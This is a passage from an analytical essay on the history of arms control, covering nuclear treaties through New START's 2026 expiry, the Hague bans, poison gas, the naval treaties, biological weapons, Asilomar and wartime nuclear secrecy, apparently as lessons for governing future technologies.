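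By then the Soviet Union had about as many long-range land-based missiles as the United States, and was adding more every year. The Americans were not adding launchers, but they were ahead in missile defence. Each side therefore had a programme that the other wanted to stop. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that depended on each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two small sites. The Interim Agreement placed a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles and submarine missiles.

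If one country can shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival will want to build more of them. The rival will also fear a surprise attack, since the defence would only have to stop the missiles that survived the attack. Without defences, each side could in theory keep enough missiles to retaliate and build no more. Thomas Schelling regarded the 1972 agreements as the high point of arms control.

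Parity was always approximate, and seems to have meant that each side could point to some measure on which it was ahead. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 2,350 launchers and the United States with 1,710. Nixon could accept this because the United States had more bombers and warheads, and was already fitting several warheads to a single missile, which the agreement did not limit. The Senate was less comfortable with the gap and asked for equal numbers in the next agreement.

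Both countries checked compliance with photographic satellites, without on-site inspections, and the treaty forbade interfering with the satellites. The agreement limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads, largely because satellites can count silos and submarines but not spare missiles in a warehouse.

### Eleven agreements

The table gives the main nuclear agreements up to 2000.

| Agreement | Formal talks began | Signed | Entered into force | What became of it |
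|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | In force |
| Outer Space Treaty | July 1966 | January 1967 | October 1967 | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | In force; made permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Seabed Treaty | March 1969 | February 1971 | May 1972 | In force |
| SALT I (ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement) | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | Interim Agreement expired in 1977; United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
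| Threshold Test Ban | June 1974 | July 1974 | December 1990 | In force |
| SALT II | November 1972 | June 1979 | Never | Both sides largely kept to it until the United States exceeded its limits in 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | Expired in December 2009 |
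| START II | February 1992 | January 1993 | Never | Russia renounced it in 2002 |
| Comprehensive test ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | Never | Not in force; Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 |

Most of the starting dates mark the first negotiating session, but three involve a choice. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, August 1965 is when the United States submitted a draft to the disarmament committee in Geneva, although the General Assembly had asked for such a treaty in 1961. Experts opened technical talks on the Threshold Test Ban only a month before Nixon and Brezhnev signed it, though test limits had been under discussion for years. START II had no opening session. George Bush and Boris Yeltsin exchanged proposals at the end of January 1992 and met at Camp David on 1 February, and their ministers then took over the negotiations. The INF and START I talks include a break from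 late 1983 to March 1985, after the Soviet Union walked out over new American missiles in Europe.

The agreements still in force restrict where states may put nuclear weapons, how they may test them or who may own them. Every agreement in the table that capped or cut the two largest arsenals has ended or never entered into force. Banning nuclear weapons from the seabed, where no state had put any, was easier than repeatedly agreeing on how many missiles each side could have. Most of the caps had expiry dates, so states had to renew or replace them as political conditions changed. SALT II took almost seven years to negotiate. Six months after it was signed, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and President Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

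The INF Treaty of 1987 broke with earlier practice in two ways. It abolished a class of missiles, those with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and it let each side's inspectors enter the other's bases and monitor the gates of a missile factory. Soviet governments had refused this kind of access since the Baruch Plan of 1946. START I, signed in 1991, extended on-site inspection to long-range forces. That year the American and Soviet presidents also made large reciprocal cuts in short-range weapons without a treaty.

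### What made agreement possible

Fear helped arms control when the Soviet and American governments felt it at the same time, and often when they feared a third country. Shared fear fits the test ban, which followed within ten months of the Cuban crisis. Fear was also widespread in 1946, at least among scientists and the public, and again during the Berlin crisis of 1961, but no agreement followed in 1946, and in 1961 testing resumed. The two governments could agree about a German or an Indian bomb while they disagreed about nearly everything between themselves.

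In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron adds that by the late 1960s the American and Soviet governments both faced allies and citizens who were tired of paying for the Cold War, and that a treaty was one way to calm them.

Parity between the United States and the Soviet Union mattered for some agreements and hardly at all for others. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal forces among the factors that might have saved international control in 1946, and SALT I had to wait until the Soviet Union had caught up. But the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963, when the United States had more than six times as many warheads, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. Rivals seem to need rough equality when they are fixing the size of their forces, because any ceiling makes the existing gap official, whereas a ban on a practice, such as testing in the air, does not.

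Verification methods limited what diplomats could agree to. The test ban covered only the explosions that distant instruments could detect, and SALT I's limits applied to what satellites could see. Satellites partly resolved Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because they let each side observe the other without access to its sites. Both governments had built the satellites to find targets and only later used them to verify treaties.

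Verification also depended on politics. The Soviet Union refused to allow more than three inspections a year in 1963 but accepted hundreds under the INF Treaty, and no new instrument explains the change. In the meantime Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, and he wanted to spend less on weapons and was less afraid of what foreigners might see. Ronald Reagan also had to be willing to negotiate with him. At Reykjavik in 1986 they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons but disagreed over American plans for missile defence. They still signed the INF Treaty fourteen months later.

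Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* gives some of the credit to Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The declaration may have helped, but the five recognised nuclear powers endorsed the same statement in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

### Advantage and luck

By 1985, Schelling himself had doubts about whether these treaties made anyone safer. He complained that since 1972 negotiators had argued about numbers of weapons while the weapons kept improving in accuracy, speed and other qualities that make a first strike tempting.

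Cameron argues that the treaties make more sense as an effort by the superpowers to keep the world divided between them and avoid a war over it than as a pursuit of the stable balance Schelling had in mind. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept other countries weaker, and American leaders went on seeking an edge over the Soviet Union within the rules. McNamara told the Senate that the test ban could increase American superiority because the United States was better at testing underground. Allies who relied on American protection wanted to hear this, as did hawks in Congress, whose votes were needed for the treaty. Getting any treaties at all depended partly on accepting the new weapons that worried Schelling.

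Governments often signed arms control agreements for advantage, but advantage and safety were not always opposed. A nuclear-armed West Germany would have threatened Soviet influence and might also have started a war. The INF Treaty is harder to explain by advantage, at least on the Soviet side, because the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846. Governments seem to have signed when they expected to gain, and the gain was sometimes greater safety. No proposal succeeded in this period that would have made the world safer but ended a leading power's lead. The Baruch Plan was one such proposal, since it would have ended the American lead, and it was never carried out.

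Luck also makes the record look better than it was. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer's later account, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to get the torpedo ready, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. The danger remained twenty years after the test ban and eleven years after SALT I.

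We cannot infer that it was safe to wait seventeen years for an agreement just because the wait ended well enough. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had led to nuclear war, nobody would cite the test ban of 1963 as a success of patient diplomacy. The timing was also lucky, because Kennedy was killed within four months of the Moscow talks and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in 1964.

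### After New START

The last treaty in the line that began with SALT I was New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The parties had already used the single five-year extension the treaty allowed, so the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

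Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Donald Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. The day after the limits expired, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said both sides saw the need to start talks soon. Asked about a rumoured informal deal to observe the limits for six months, he said it was hard to imagine any informal extension in this field.

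The two countries had gone without binding limits before. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, SALT II never entered into force, and START I did so only in December 1994. For those seventeen years no treaty in force capped their long-range missiles and bombers, so the Los Angeles Times is not quite right to describe New START's expiry as the end of more than five decades of binding limits. In 1977 each government announced that it would keep observing the expired agreement as long as the other did, and for some years this more or less worked.

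A weaker arrangement of this kind may exist now. Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the news agency's reporting, describes a Russian moratorium on exceeding the New START limits, with a condition for the United States. The Russian Foreign Ministry also considers both parties free to choose their next steps. Without inspections, each side has to judge the other's actions from satellites and other intelligence, and satellites cannot reliably count the warheads inside a missile.

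American officials met Russian and then Chinese counterparts in Geneva later in February to discuss a treaty with more members. China is the main difficulty. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has long held that the other two should make deep cuts before asking it to accept limits. Russia wants the British and French arsenals to count too. Two rivals could reach rough parity by finding one exchange that both could defend. It is not obvious what parity would mean for three countries whose arsenals differ this much, or for five if Britain and France are included.

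On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. The nuclear part of their declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full, is two sentences long. The first repeats the Reagan-Gorbachev line about nuclear war, and the second promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals.

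In one hint of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the others cut first, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China still seems to make the demand in private, since Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called a hard thing to do. American and Chinese officials have also been meeting quietly this year about American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing, which the comprehensive test ban would forbid if it were in force.

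A dialogue on risks could still produce hotlines or advance notice of launches, and Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism at the summit. Such confidence-building measures make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their forces. At the end of 2026 no treaty caps the arsenals of the United States, Russia or China. The day after the summit, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that it might become a starting point but that there was no reason to expect bilateral or trilateral negotiations soon, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

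## Limits on warships, bombing, poison gas and biology

Almost everyone agrees that nuclear weapons called for some kind of international agreement, but they may be a poor guide to the technologies in the second premise, which nobody has built yet. During the twentieth century governments also tried to limit bombing, poison gas, battleships and germ weapons, and in the 1970s biologists briefly limited their own experiments. An invention needs an agreement only if the world would be clearly worse off without the agreement, so in each case we have to ask what the rule changed and how soon it came.

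### The Hague bans of 1899

In 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited other governments to a disarmament conference, lamenting the burden of armaments on all nations. According to American Heritage's *Disarmament Conferences*, his more immediate problem was that Russia could not afford both the new field guns its rivals were buying and the warships it wanted. The delegates met at The Hague in 1899 and did not agree to limit the size of armies or navies. They did set up a court of arbitration, which American Heritage treats as the conference's only result, and they also adopted several declarations on particular weapons, including two on weapons that hardly existed.

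The first, *Declaration (IV,1)*, banned dropping explosives from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature", which would include aeroplanes. The delegates at first favoured a permanent ban. An American officer, William Crozier, persuaded them to limit it to five years, arguing that later aircraft might be accurate enough to shorten battles and so save lives.

The ban expired in September 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers' first flight. A second conference renewed it in 1907, to last until the end of a third conference, which never met. Schindler and Toman (1988) explain in their note on the *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* that progress in aviation had by then made the great powers more reserved. Only Britain and the United States ratified the renewal among the great powers, while France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign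 or did not ratify it.

In 1911 an Italian airman dropped small bombs by hand near Tripoli, and during the First World War German air raids killed more than 1,200 people in Britain. Governments had accepted the ban on bombing from the air when such bombing was useless, and most lost interest in the ban once bombing became effective.

The second ban, the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, had no expiry date. The parties promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that gas might be more humane than shells that maimed people and might produce decisive results.

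Both declarations applied only in wars between parties, and stopped applying as soon as a country outside the agreement joined the war. Neither provided a way to check compliance, though a gas attack would have been obvious without inspectors.

Germany fired shells containing chemical irritants on the Western Front in October 1914 and against the Russians in January 1915. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* recounts that the shells had little effect, so the Germans looked for another method. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, they opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches.

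Germany argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. A British minister conceded in the House of Commons the next month that Germany had a point on the wording, but said the declaration was obviously aimed at the gas and not at the means of spreading it (Hansard 1915). Germany's argument also failed because, as Mattox (2020) points out in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, separate Hague rules prohibited poison and poisoned weapons, and hardly anyone disputed that chlorine was poison.

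Better wording would probably not have saved the ban. The British general Charles Ferguson called gas a cowardly form of warfare but said Britain must copy it if that was necessary to win. Britain released chlorine that September, and both sides later fired gas shells, which the declaration clearly forbade. By Mattox's figures, gas caused about 1.29 million casualties in the war, including about 90,000 deaths.

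### Rules for bombers

The powers tried again after the war. In 1922 the Washington Conference, which also limited battleships, appointed a commission of lawyers from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands to write rules for radio and aircraft in wartime. The commission did not try to revive the ban because its members thought no government would restrict its own use of such a powerful weapon when an enemy might not do the same.

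The Commission of Jurists' *Hague Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy, 1923* forbade bombing meant to terrorise civilians, and permitted attacks only on military objectives such as troops, depots and important arms factories. Away from the fighting on land, crews could not attack even these targets if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. The delegates argued most about this last rule. The Dutch and the Japanese wanted to ban all bombing of towns outside the battle area, while the Americans wanted commanders to weigh the importance of the target against the danger to civilians.

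No government adopted the rules in binding form. In April 1930 a British minister told the Commons that the powers concerned had not all agreed, so Britain had taken no steps to ratify (Hansard 1930). When the Second World War began, Britain, France and Germany accepted an appeal from President Roosevelt not to bomb civilians. German aircraft bombed Warsaw within weeks, and the restraint in western Europe ended in 1940. By 1945 bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in Germany and Japan.

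Bombing gives the second premise some of its strongest support among these cases, because the harm was enormous and lawyers had drafted a rule against it sixteen years before the war. It is much less clear that signing the rule would have helped, because air forces expected to win by bombing cities and the draft included few penalties for violators beyond a duty to pay compensation.

### Why armies left gas alone after 1939

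Governments did agree to prohibit the use of gas in war, in the Geneva Protocol of June 1925, ten years after the gas attack at Ypres. The protocol also prohibited the use of bacteriological weapons, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's reference page *Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases*. States could still make and store both. Many parties also reserved the right to retaliate with the same weapons, so in practice the protocol was a promise not to use them first. It had no inspectors. The United States signed it but did not ratify it until 1975.

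In the Second World War the main powers in Europe kept large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another on the battlefield. Possible explanations are the protocol, each side's fear of reprisals, and the limited effectiveness of gas as a weapon.

Law cannot have been the main reason that armies seldom used gas in battle during the Second World War. Britain had ratified the Geneva Protocol, yet in 1940 it prepared to spray mustard gas on a German invasion force whether or not the Germans had used gas first. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties when Italian aircraft attacked Ethiopians with mustard gas in 1935 and 1936. Revulsion at gas did not restrain the German government either, which used it to murder more than two million people in its extermination camps.

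Fear of reprisal explains the pattern better. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate with it. Churchill publicly warned in 1942 that if Germany gassed the Russians, Britain would gas German cities, and Roosevelt made a similar threat in 1943. Germany had by then developed nerve agents, far more lethal than anything the Allies had, but Hitler's chemical experts told him that the Allies probably had them too. This mistaken advice may have helped deter him.

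The poor military value of gas also matters, and Mattox suggests it is the main reason great powers have mostly avoided chemical weapons since the First World War. Gas depends on the weather, can blow back on the attacker, and is dangerous to store and move. Masks and protective clothing reduce its effect, and an advancing army would have to cross the ground it had just contaminated. But gas worked against people without masks in Ethiopia, so this explanation only covers wars between well-equipped armies.

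In July 1944, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of using gas on Germany. They argued against using gas because they doubted that it would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate.

The Pacific war is an awkward case for both explanations. American planners considered gassing Japanese troops dug into caves on islands such as Iwo Jima. Gas would have been useful there, and Japan had little means of retaliating except against China. Roosevelt would not allow it. The United States had not ratified the protocol, so if anything besides prudence held him back, it was probably a moral objection that the protocol expressed and may have strengthened.

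Fear of reprisal did not stop either side from bombing cities. Thomas Schelling's explanation was that enemies can both recognise "no gas" as a line without discussing it, while any limit on how much to bomb, or where, invites argument. If he was right, the Geneva Protocol may have helped mainly by making that line familiar. Such an agreement can help without inspections, but only when the parties already have reasons to hold back. States did not ban the possession of chemical weapons worldwide until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

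### Battleships and cruisers

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship to carry only heavy guns, and made every older battleship obsolete, including its own. In February 1922, less than three months after the Washington conference opened, the Washington Naval Treaty limited the fleets that had followed *Dreadnought*.

According to American Heritage, the American government wanted to hold down the Japanese navy, match the British one, and cut British spending so that Britain could repay its war debts to the United States. Britain and the United States could each keep about 500,000 tons of battleships and Japan about 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 1.75 each on the same scale. The signatories scrapped some ships and abandoned others half-built. They also limited aircraft carriers, in case anyone turned surplus battleships into carriers.

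Japan had asked for a ratio of 10:7 with the United States. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that it would settle for 10:6. In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications in most of their western Pacific territories, which made Japan's 300,000 tons of warships much more effective near Japan than elsewhere.

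The treaty had no inspectors and did not need them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes officials in London, Washington and Paris who all thought it nearly impossible to build a battleship secretly. The ships were enormous, were built in the open and took years to finish, so spies and newspapers would report a new one long before it could fight. They were worse at noticing when a ship was somewhat heavier than its owner claimed. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers did exceed their limit, but governments judged that small excesses would matter little.

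Rivalry then moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty had not limited. To stop countries from building battleships under another name, the delegates had defined a cruiser as a ship of at most 10,000 tons with guns of at most eight inches. American admirals decided to build theirs to these limits. These heavy cruisers could outgun the usual British ones, which had six-inch guns and displaced between 5,000 and 8,000 tons.

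The navies then had to work out how many light cruisers equalled one heavy cruiser. Heavy cruisers' guns had a longer range, but crews could load light cruisers' shells by hand and fire faster, and only a battle would have shown whether range or rate of fire mattered more. A conference in Geneva in 1927 broke up over this, after the American admiral Hilary Jones announced that his navy needed twenty-five heavy cruisers.

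The London Naval Treaty of 1930 settled the question by letting the United States trade heavy cruisers for light ones. For each of its last three heavy cruisers that it chose not to build, it could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. The treaty also limited destroyers and submarines. Japan was allowed about 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. These were better terms than it had for battleships, although American Heritage says the ratio was the same in all these classes. Japanese nationalists were still furious, and that November one of them shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the next year.

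In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington Treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new conference in London. The Washington Treaty and the earlier London treaty both expired at the end of 1936, except for the London treaty's rules on submarine warfare. Germany had never been a party to the Washington limits and had already repudiated the much stricter ones imposed on it in 1919.

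For more than a decade the naval powers spent less on large warships than they otherwise would have, but more on cruisers. The United States and Japan also each converted two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Japan's two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. By then the carrier was replacing the battleship as the most important warship, but the agreement had ended because Japan's leaders wanted to dominate East Asia and would no longer accept a smaller fleet. Research ten times as fast would have produced better carriers sooner, but it would not obviously have moved Japan's withdrawal from 1934 to 1923.

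### When inspection gives too much away

In the same years the powers tried and failed to limit armies and air forces. The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in 1932 with about sixty delegations and petered out in 1934 without a signed agreement. The difficulties began before Adolf Hitler came to power in 1933, though his rule would have wrecked most agreements.

Coe and Vaynman explain the contrast by the trade-off between transparency and security that helped defeat international control of the atomic bomb in 1946. In their model, one state may build a weapon, and the other wants to be sure it is not doing so. If spies and satellites already provide enough monitoring to deter the first state from cheating, the two can agree without inspections. If not, they can agree on inspections only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating would not reveal so much that the second state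 is tempted to attack the first or out-build it. Otherwise, no level of inspection will work, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Spies were enough to check limits on battleships. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and armies because conscription could expand them quickly. Reliable limits on either would have required inspectors. Inspection could have worked, since the Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after 1919 and thought the method effective. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home, because its Admiralty feared they would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen and that France would then stop believing British promises to defend it. The United States did not want inspections to reveal its defences in the Philippines to the Japanese.

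The same difficulty can make a state appear to be hiding weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to verify that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq obstructed them most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons there. But he lived in the palaces, the service protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have helped it remove him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003.

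In the model, two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except whether each was complying, however tempting it was to cheat and however fast the weapon could be built. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more of a head start than it would have had without a deal. Faster technology therefore makes a deal harder only because it requires closer monitoring, which exposes more secrets. The battleship limits could rely on spies because a battleship took years to build. If a comparable weapon took three months, spies might report it too late, and the same agreement would need inspectors, whom Britain, for one, would have refused.

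Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The estimate shows how important these cases were, but not that the trade-off explains 40% of all failures. Officials who dislike a limit for other reasons also have an incentive to complain that inspectors would spy. Still, the British evidence is hard to dismiss as an excuse, because much of it comes from secret papers in which ministers had no need to impress anybody.

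### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 looks at first like a counterexample. A germ weapons laboratory is small and looks like a vaccine laboratory, so spies should find it hard to detect. Yet states agreed to give up these weapons completely, without providing for inspections. A party that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

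Governments could agree to ban biological weapons because they thought they were giving up very little. German agents had infected Allied horses and mules with disease during the First World War, and Japan had spread plague in China during the Second, but generals disliked weapons that acted slowly and might infect their own side. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) argues that monitoring seemed less essential because some powerful countries considered biological weapons less effective than others they had. He also argues that the later convention on chemical weapons did get inspectors because those weapons looked more useful in battle.

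In Coe and Vaynman's terms, governments believed that the temptation to cheat was small, so a little monitoring would be enough. They were wrong about the Soviet Union, which within about two years of signing set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons under the cover of making medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together came to employ tens of thousands of people.

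In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

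From 1995 to 2001, states negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would still miss cheating and would expose American defensive research and drug companies' secrets. This is almost the same problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, except that many of the secrets here were commercial.

Trager thinks the Biological Weapons Convention mattered despite the Soviet violation. Hardly any government now claims to possess biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be very sure what states would have built without it. The convention may have kept many countries from starting programmes they only half wanted, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted one most.

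### Asilomar

The rule adopted fastest in this section came from scientists rather than governments. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses, and in 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria would copy such recombinant DNA. Some biologists worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

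In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if precautions matched the estimated danger. Laboratories would use bacteria too weak to survive outside, and would do the more hazardous experiments in sealed cabinets with filtered air. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, three years after Cohen and Boyer's experiments and almost four after Berg's.

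Local safety committees checked the work, and a university that broke the rules could lose its federal grants. Companies followed the rules voluntarily. From 1978 the institutes repeatedly relaxed the guidelines as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments.

This speed was possible because few laboratories could do the work, most of the American ones depended on the same funder, and the work was not yet very profitable. Each scientist also had little to lose from pausing for some months if everyone else paused too.

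The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Critics have objected ever since that a group of biologists reduced a question about power to one about laboratory safety. Berg replied that the meeting had little time and that such uses were still speculative. The lack of time was a fair reason, but calling the uses speculative looks weaker in hindsight, because the Soviet government was already planning to use genetic engineering in weapons. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, and the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force four weeks after it ended.

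Asilomar therefore shows that experts can agree within about three years on how to prevent accidents they all want to avoid. It is weak evidence that rival states could agree as quickly to limit a weapon that one of them wants. Preventing the accidents also turned out not to require a treaty, although other countries wrote similar guidelines of their own.

### The cases that leave no treaty behind

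Counting how many arms control treaties worked overstates how often arms control succeeds, because it leaves out failures that never produced a signed treaty. Coe and Vaynman's evidence suggests that these are most of the cases. The table includes two of them.

| Agreement or attempt | Timing | What it would limit | How states would check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration, 1899 | 12 years before the first bomb from an aeroplane | Explosives dropped from the air | No provision | Expired in 1905; most great powers stayed out of the renewal |
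| Gas declaration, 1899 | 16 years before Ypres | Shells meant only to spread gas | No provision | Both sides broke it in the First World War |
| Washington and London naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | 16 and 24 years after HMS *Dreadnought* | Size and number of warships | Spies and newspapers | Mostly held until Japan left; expired at the end of 1936 |
| Air-warfare rules, 1923 | 12 years after the first bomb from an aeroplane | Targets of bombing | No general provision | No state adopted them as binding |
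| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 10 years after Ypres | Use of gas and germs in war | No provision | Italy broke it in Ethiopia; the main powers in Europe did not use gas in battle |
| Limits on armies and air forces, 1932–34 | No agreement | Troops, aircraft and heavy weapons | France wanted inspectors; Britain refused | Talks collapsed |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | More than 50 years after the first modern attacks | Development and possession | Complaint to the Security Council | The Soviet Union broke it secretly |
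| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | 3 to 4 years after the first experiments | Laboratory work | Grants and local committees | Scientists followed them; the institutes later relaxed them |

Even this list contains only weapons that somebody tried to limit. Recent attempts can be missing too, because talks that produce no agreement attract little attention. Trager recounts that in December 2021, after eight years of discussion about weapons that choose their own targets, governments in Geneva barely agreed to ten more days of talks.

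The same bias can make agreements look more necessary than they are, because governments rarely negotiate over weapons that never caught on. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which would scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The proposal never became a treaty, and no army is known to have used such a weapon in war.

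## Containment: keeping a dangerous technology from spreading

The main ways to keep a technology in few hands are secrecy, control of materials, export controls and voluntary restraint. Secrecy works only while everyone who could make the discovery keeps quiet, including scientists in other countries. It must also conceal that a secret exists. Control of materials works only if the technology depends on something scarce that inspectors can find and count. Export controls require few enough suppliers to reach agreement, and officials who can tell how a buyer intends to use a machine. Voluntary restraint requires the people who could build the technology to prefer going without it, and usually to believe that their neighbours will do the same.

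Governments and scientists have tried all four on nuclear weapons, starting with secrecy.

### Secrecy among physicists

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep nuclear research secret before anyone knew whether a bomb was possible. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty so that it would not be published. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, nobody knew whether a splitting uranium atom released neutrons, which could split more atoms and might sustain a chain reaction. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group, to warn him that physicists might soon want to withhold results on this question.

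In March Joliot-Curie's group found the neutrons and published. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working separately at Columbia University, found them too, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers back. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris and Britain to propose that everyone do the same. British physicists were willing. Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish, partly because some American results had already reached the press. In April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and by the end of the month German scientists had written to their government about possible uranium explosives. The Americans gave up and published as well.

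Voluntary secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. Fermi agreed to withhold a measurement showing that graphite, which is fairly cheap, would work in a reactor. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review American journals' papers on fission, and authors voluntarily held back the sensitive ones. German researchers measured graphite badly, ruled it out, and came to depend on heavy water, which was much scarcer. Fermi's result might have corrected them. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German project was also short of money and official interest.

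*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that he had limited or ambiguous success, though his efforts probably helped bring about the later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could do.

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery of his own and found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin. Soviet intelligence had already reported on British bomb research the previous autumn, so Flyorov's letter was only one of several warnings.

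Spies then got past the much stricter secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design, and historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The bombing of Hiroshima also showed every government that an atomic bomb would work, more convincingly than any spy could have.

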